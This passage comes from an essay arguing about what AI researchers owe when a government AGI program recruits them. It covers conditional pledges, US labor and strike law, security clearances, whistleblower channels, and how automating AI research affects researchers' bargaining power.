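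A researcher who thinks that any AGI would almost certainly kill everyone will find these aims too modest. She may still have reason to pursue inspection with less worried colleagues, since inspectors might find evidence that would change those colleagues' minds. But she should not tell them that inspection is all she wants if she plans to use the group to close the program.

### Before recruitment

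*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, uses the Manhattan Project to argue that scientists have considerable influence and therefore responsibility. The atomic scientists organized only after the bomb existed. AI researchers could organize before a national program exists, while they can still speak freely, so their duty is probably most demanding at that stage.

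A researcher should first ask, as Collins does, whether an existing body can deal with the problem. The Super Intelligence Force is an obvious candidate. Trump has said that it will consult public interest groups and AI companies, and its report is due in February, so she can send it her views now. But its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead, so she can't rely on it to restrain a program with the same aim. Congress can fund a program, refuse to fund it or attach conditions. The White Rabbit Report says that Democrats won both chambers in November, so new members will soon be deciding what to ask about AI, and she could write to them in an afternoon.

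Her next step is to talk to colleagues who might receive the same job offer. Many AI researchers already know one another through open letters and group chats, so they are less scattered than people in most professions. She can ask what would persuade them to join a government program, what would make them refuse, and whether their answers depend on what the others decide. They can draft common terms before any recruiter calls. A conditional pledge suits this stage especially well because the signers don't yet have government salaries to lose and can explain why they are signing without revealing secrets.

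The researcher can organize with others against a program before it exists, as the eighteen Göttingen physicists did in 1957. Their refusal mattered partly because it was on record before anyone needed them. She doesn't have to oppose every possible program, and could pledge to join only a program that has independent inspectors and a legal way to report danger.

A researcher may still have reason to join, because the program may hire careless people if careful ones stay away, and a safety expert inside might catch an error that nobody else would. This reason is stronger for her than for George in the chemical weapons example, because her job would be meant to reduce the harm. But it holds only if she has the authority to act on what she finds. Ten safety researchers who negotiate their terms together can get that authority more easily than ten hired separately.

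### On joining

By the time she receives an offer, the researcher should know who would employ her, because American labor law treats people in the same building differently depending on their employer. Private contractors run all but one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. The National Labor Relations Act covers their staff, as it does the staff of AI companies, but not federal employees.

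| Position | Union | Strike | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal civilian employee | Allowed in many agencies, but not the FBI, CIA or NSA, nor where the president has excluded an agency on security grounds | A crime | May resign |
| Employee of a contractor or AI company | Allowed, except for supervisors | Allowed, with legal protection if it concerns working conditions | May resign |
| Member of the armed forces | Banned | Banned | Bound for a term of service |

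Federal law makes striking against the government punishable by a fine and up to a year and a day in prison. In 1981 President Reagan fired more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who would not return to work. New federal employees also sign an affidavit that they will not strike while they work for the government, so a researcher who signed it while planning a walkout would be lying under oath.

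The security limits on unions reach well beyond the spy agencies. The president may exclude from federal union rules any agency, or part of one, whose main work is intelligence, investigation or national security, if he decides the rules cannot apply there without harming security. In March 2025 Trump used this power to end bargaining rights across much of the government, including most of the Departments of Defense and Energy. Unions challenged the order in court. A national AGI program would fit the stated reason for these exclusions more clearly than many of the offices Trump named.

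Contractors' staff are in a better position, but the president can ask a federal court to suspend a strike for up to 80 days if it would endanger national health or safety and affects a large enough part of an industry.

These rules limit what a pledge can sensibly contain. A promise to stop work on a certain date commits federal employees to a crime. A promise to resign, or not to accept a job, generally does not, although a court might treat a mass resignation as a strike if the staff meant to return once they won concessions. Organizers should have a lawyer review the text before anyone signs it.

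The researcher should also settle some questions with the recruiter before she accepts:

- Who can order a halt, and does that person answer to the official responsible for finishing on time?
- Which outsiders have both the clearance and the right to inspect the models?
- To whom may she report a danger if her manager dismisses it?
- After leaving, may she say publicly that she left over safety, without giving details?

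She should get the answers in writing. An evasive reply is also useful, because she can tell colleagues about it before she signs anything. If the program cannot name anyone outside its management who may see its test results, she has a good reason to decline and to tell others why.

### Once inside

A clearance makes talking to colleagues much harder. People who handle classified information sign a nondisclosure agreement that still applies after they leave. They can share a secret only with someone who has a clearance and needs the information for her own work, so even two specialists with top clearances may not be allowed to compare what they know.

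Suppose the 200 specialists work in ten teams of 20, and each team may discuss its results only among its own members. The specialist worried by a test can lawfully explain it to only 19 people. Even if she persuaded them all, there would be only 20 of the 51 refusals needed, so she would need support from at least two more teams. Her most valuable allies would be people who work with several teams, such as safety testers and senior managers, because they can see whether the same problem keeps turning up.

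Classification protects information, but it does not usually cover the researcher's opinion that the program needs outside inspection. She can still lawfully ask someone on another team, for example, whether he would support inspection, without telling him what her test showed. He should give her opinion less weight than a result he had seen himself. Specialists who agreed on common terms before they joined can do better, because they already know what each would consider a reason to stop.

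If she has evidence of danger, she should take it to someone with the authority to hear it, such as an inspector general. People in the intelligence agencies can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and then, by a set procedure, to the intelligence committees of Congress. By law, the term includes serious abuses and violations of law but not differences of opinion about public policy. A specialist can use this channel to report that managers hid a failed safety test, but probably not to argue that the country should not build AGI at all. To make that argument, she should write to her representative without including any secrets.

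Her employer may punish her indirectly, through her security clearance. If she loses it, she loses the job, and the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the board that hears federal workers' appeals could not review the merits of a clearance decision. An organizer therefore risks more inside a secret program than at a company, where a dismissal may be debated publicly.

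The Justice Department also intends to guard AI technology more closely. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a unit, announced on 5 November, that will coordinate prosecutions, write guidance on prosecuting crimes involving AI, and protect American AI from misuse by foreign states and others. Its published aims don't target employees who raise safety concerns, but a specialist who discusses classified work with a foreign researcher can expect little sympathy, whatever her motives.

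If the sponsor breaks the terms she accepted, she should tell the colleagues who joined on those terms, and they should decide together whether to leave. If nobody else will go, she still has to decide whether she can keep contributing. By then she should be able to judge whether staying gives her any influence, because she will know whether anyone acted on her earlier complaints.

### How long will researchers be hard to replace?

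All of this assumes that the program needs its researchers, as it still would in late 2026. The Pentagon's trouble in replacing a single company shows how much the government depends on scarce expertise. In February, the Pentagon decided to drop Anthropic's models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported officials' plans for the move in September. In late October, Toh and Mullins still found it unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement, even though it had eight other suppliers for its classified systems.

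The same episode shows what the government may do to an organization that refuses. After labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the government reportedly put export controls on two of the company's models for 18 days in June. One court permanently blocked a key designation on constitutional and procedural grounds, but an appeals court upheld another. Harris and Cho also describe a surge in public use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A company that refuses can gain customers even if it loses contracts, but a group of individual researchers would have no product to sell.

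AI is doing more of the research. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people still supervised the work. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set its priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

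Both companies have reasons to report fast progress, since investors reward it. Independent evidence suggests slower progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

A program in which AI "leads" 26% of the work does not need 26% fewer people, because people have to supervise the AI. But if AI did replace people in that proportion, the 200 specialists would lose some of their bargaining power. The table starts from a program that needs 150 of the 200.

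| Share of specialists' work that AI takes over | Specialists still needed | Refusals needed if all 200 stay on the staff | Refusals needed if the sponsor keeps only 50 to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 51 of 200 | 51 of 200 |
| 26% | 111 | 90 of 200 | 51 of 161 |
| 50% | 75 | 126 of 200 | 51 of 125 |

Either way, a larger share of the staff has to refuse, though the increase is smaller if the sponsor dismisses people as it automates their work. These figures also treat the specialists as interchangeable. If AI takes over the routine work first, the people who choose research directions and check results may become harder to replace for a while, because everything else depends on them. A few refusals among them might then be enough, but organizers would need to recruit the most senior researchers, who usually have the most to lose and the closest ties to management.

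That advantage would end if AI could do their work too. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and according to Common Dreams, Alexander Wang, Meta's AI chief, expects that coming models could automate AI research. Companies often miss such targets, but a researcher who waits to see whether they succeed may find that her refusal no longer matters. If she organizes early and automation takes longer than expected, she loses very little.

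Researchers should ask for things that will outlast their own bargaining power. A pay rise or a promise from a friendly director can disappear as soon as the sponsor no longer needs the researchers. A law requiring inspection is harder to undo, and so is an agreement with another state that both sides have reason to keep. The researchers' organization may also need members from outside the research staff, such as the people who run the data centers, whose work AI may take longer to replace.

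### What the duty requires and what is only admirable

The duty requires the steps that take little effort and could matter a great deal. A researcher who thinks a national AGI program would be gravely dangerous should learn what is being planned, talk to colleagues before secrecy rules make that difficult, and tell them honestly what she would accept. If they propose reasonable terms, she should agree to them and keep her word. Once inside, she should report serious danger through lawful channels. She can do all this in her spare time, and none of it except the reporting puts her job at much risk.

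She is usually also required to turn down an offer if she believes that the program would do grave harm and it refuses reasonable conditions, partly because she would be helping to cause the harm. AI researchers can generally find other well-paid work, so she would give up one post and not her livelihood. She would still be required to refuse if she had tried to organize her colleagues and failed.

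Resigning after joining is a harder case. If a senior researcher with savings and several job offers is convinced that her work endangers millions of people, she can't plausibly say that leaving is too much to ask. A junior colleague may have a good excuse for staying while he looks for another position if his right to remain in the country depends on the job, or if he is paying for a parent's care. He should still be ready to support the others as far as his circumstances allow.

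Leading the effort is mostly admirable rather than required. Somebody has to call the first meeting and keep the list of names, and everyone shares that duty until somebody does it. But a researcher who does her fair share does not have to give up years of evenings or become the target of the sponsor's anger. Someone with unusual influence, such as a laboratory director whom everybody trusts, may have to do more, because a few words from her could achieve what would take others months.

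The duty rarely requires an illegal strike, even when the danger is grave. Federal employees can lawfully stop work by resigning, so a strike adds only the chance to return afterward and bargain from inside. But strikers would risk prison and break a promise made under oath. In an emergency, the 51 might be able to prevent a catastrophe only by stopping work that night and staying in the building. Breaking the law might then be justified, and it would take great courage, but a general duty to organize can't settle such a case in advance.

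The same is true of leaking secrets to the public. If a specialist has reported an imminent danger to the inspector general and to Congress, and neither has acted, she might be right to publish what she knows. She could also be wrong about the danger, or could give a rival information that its own program lacks. Few people would blame her for stopping at the lawful channels, and those who admire someone for going further usually do so because nobody could have demanded it.
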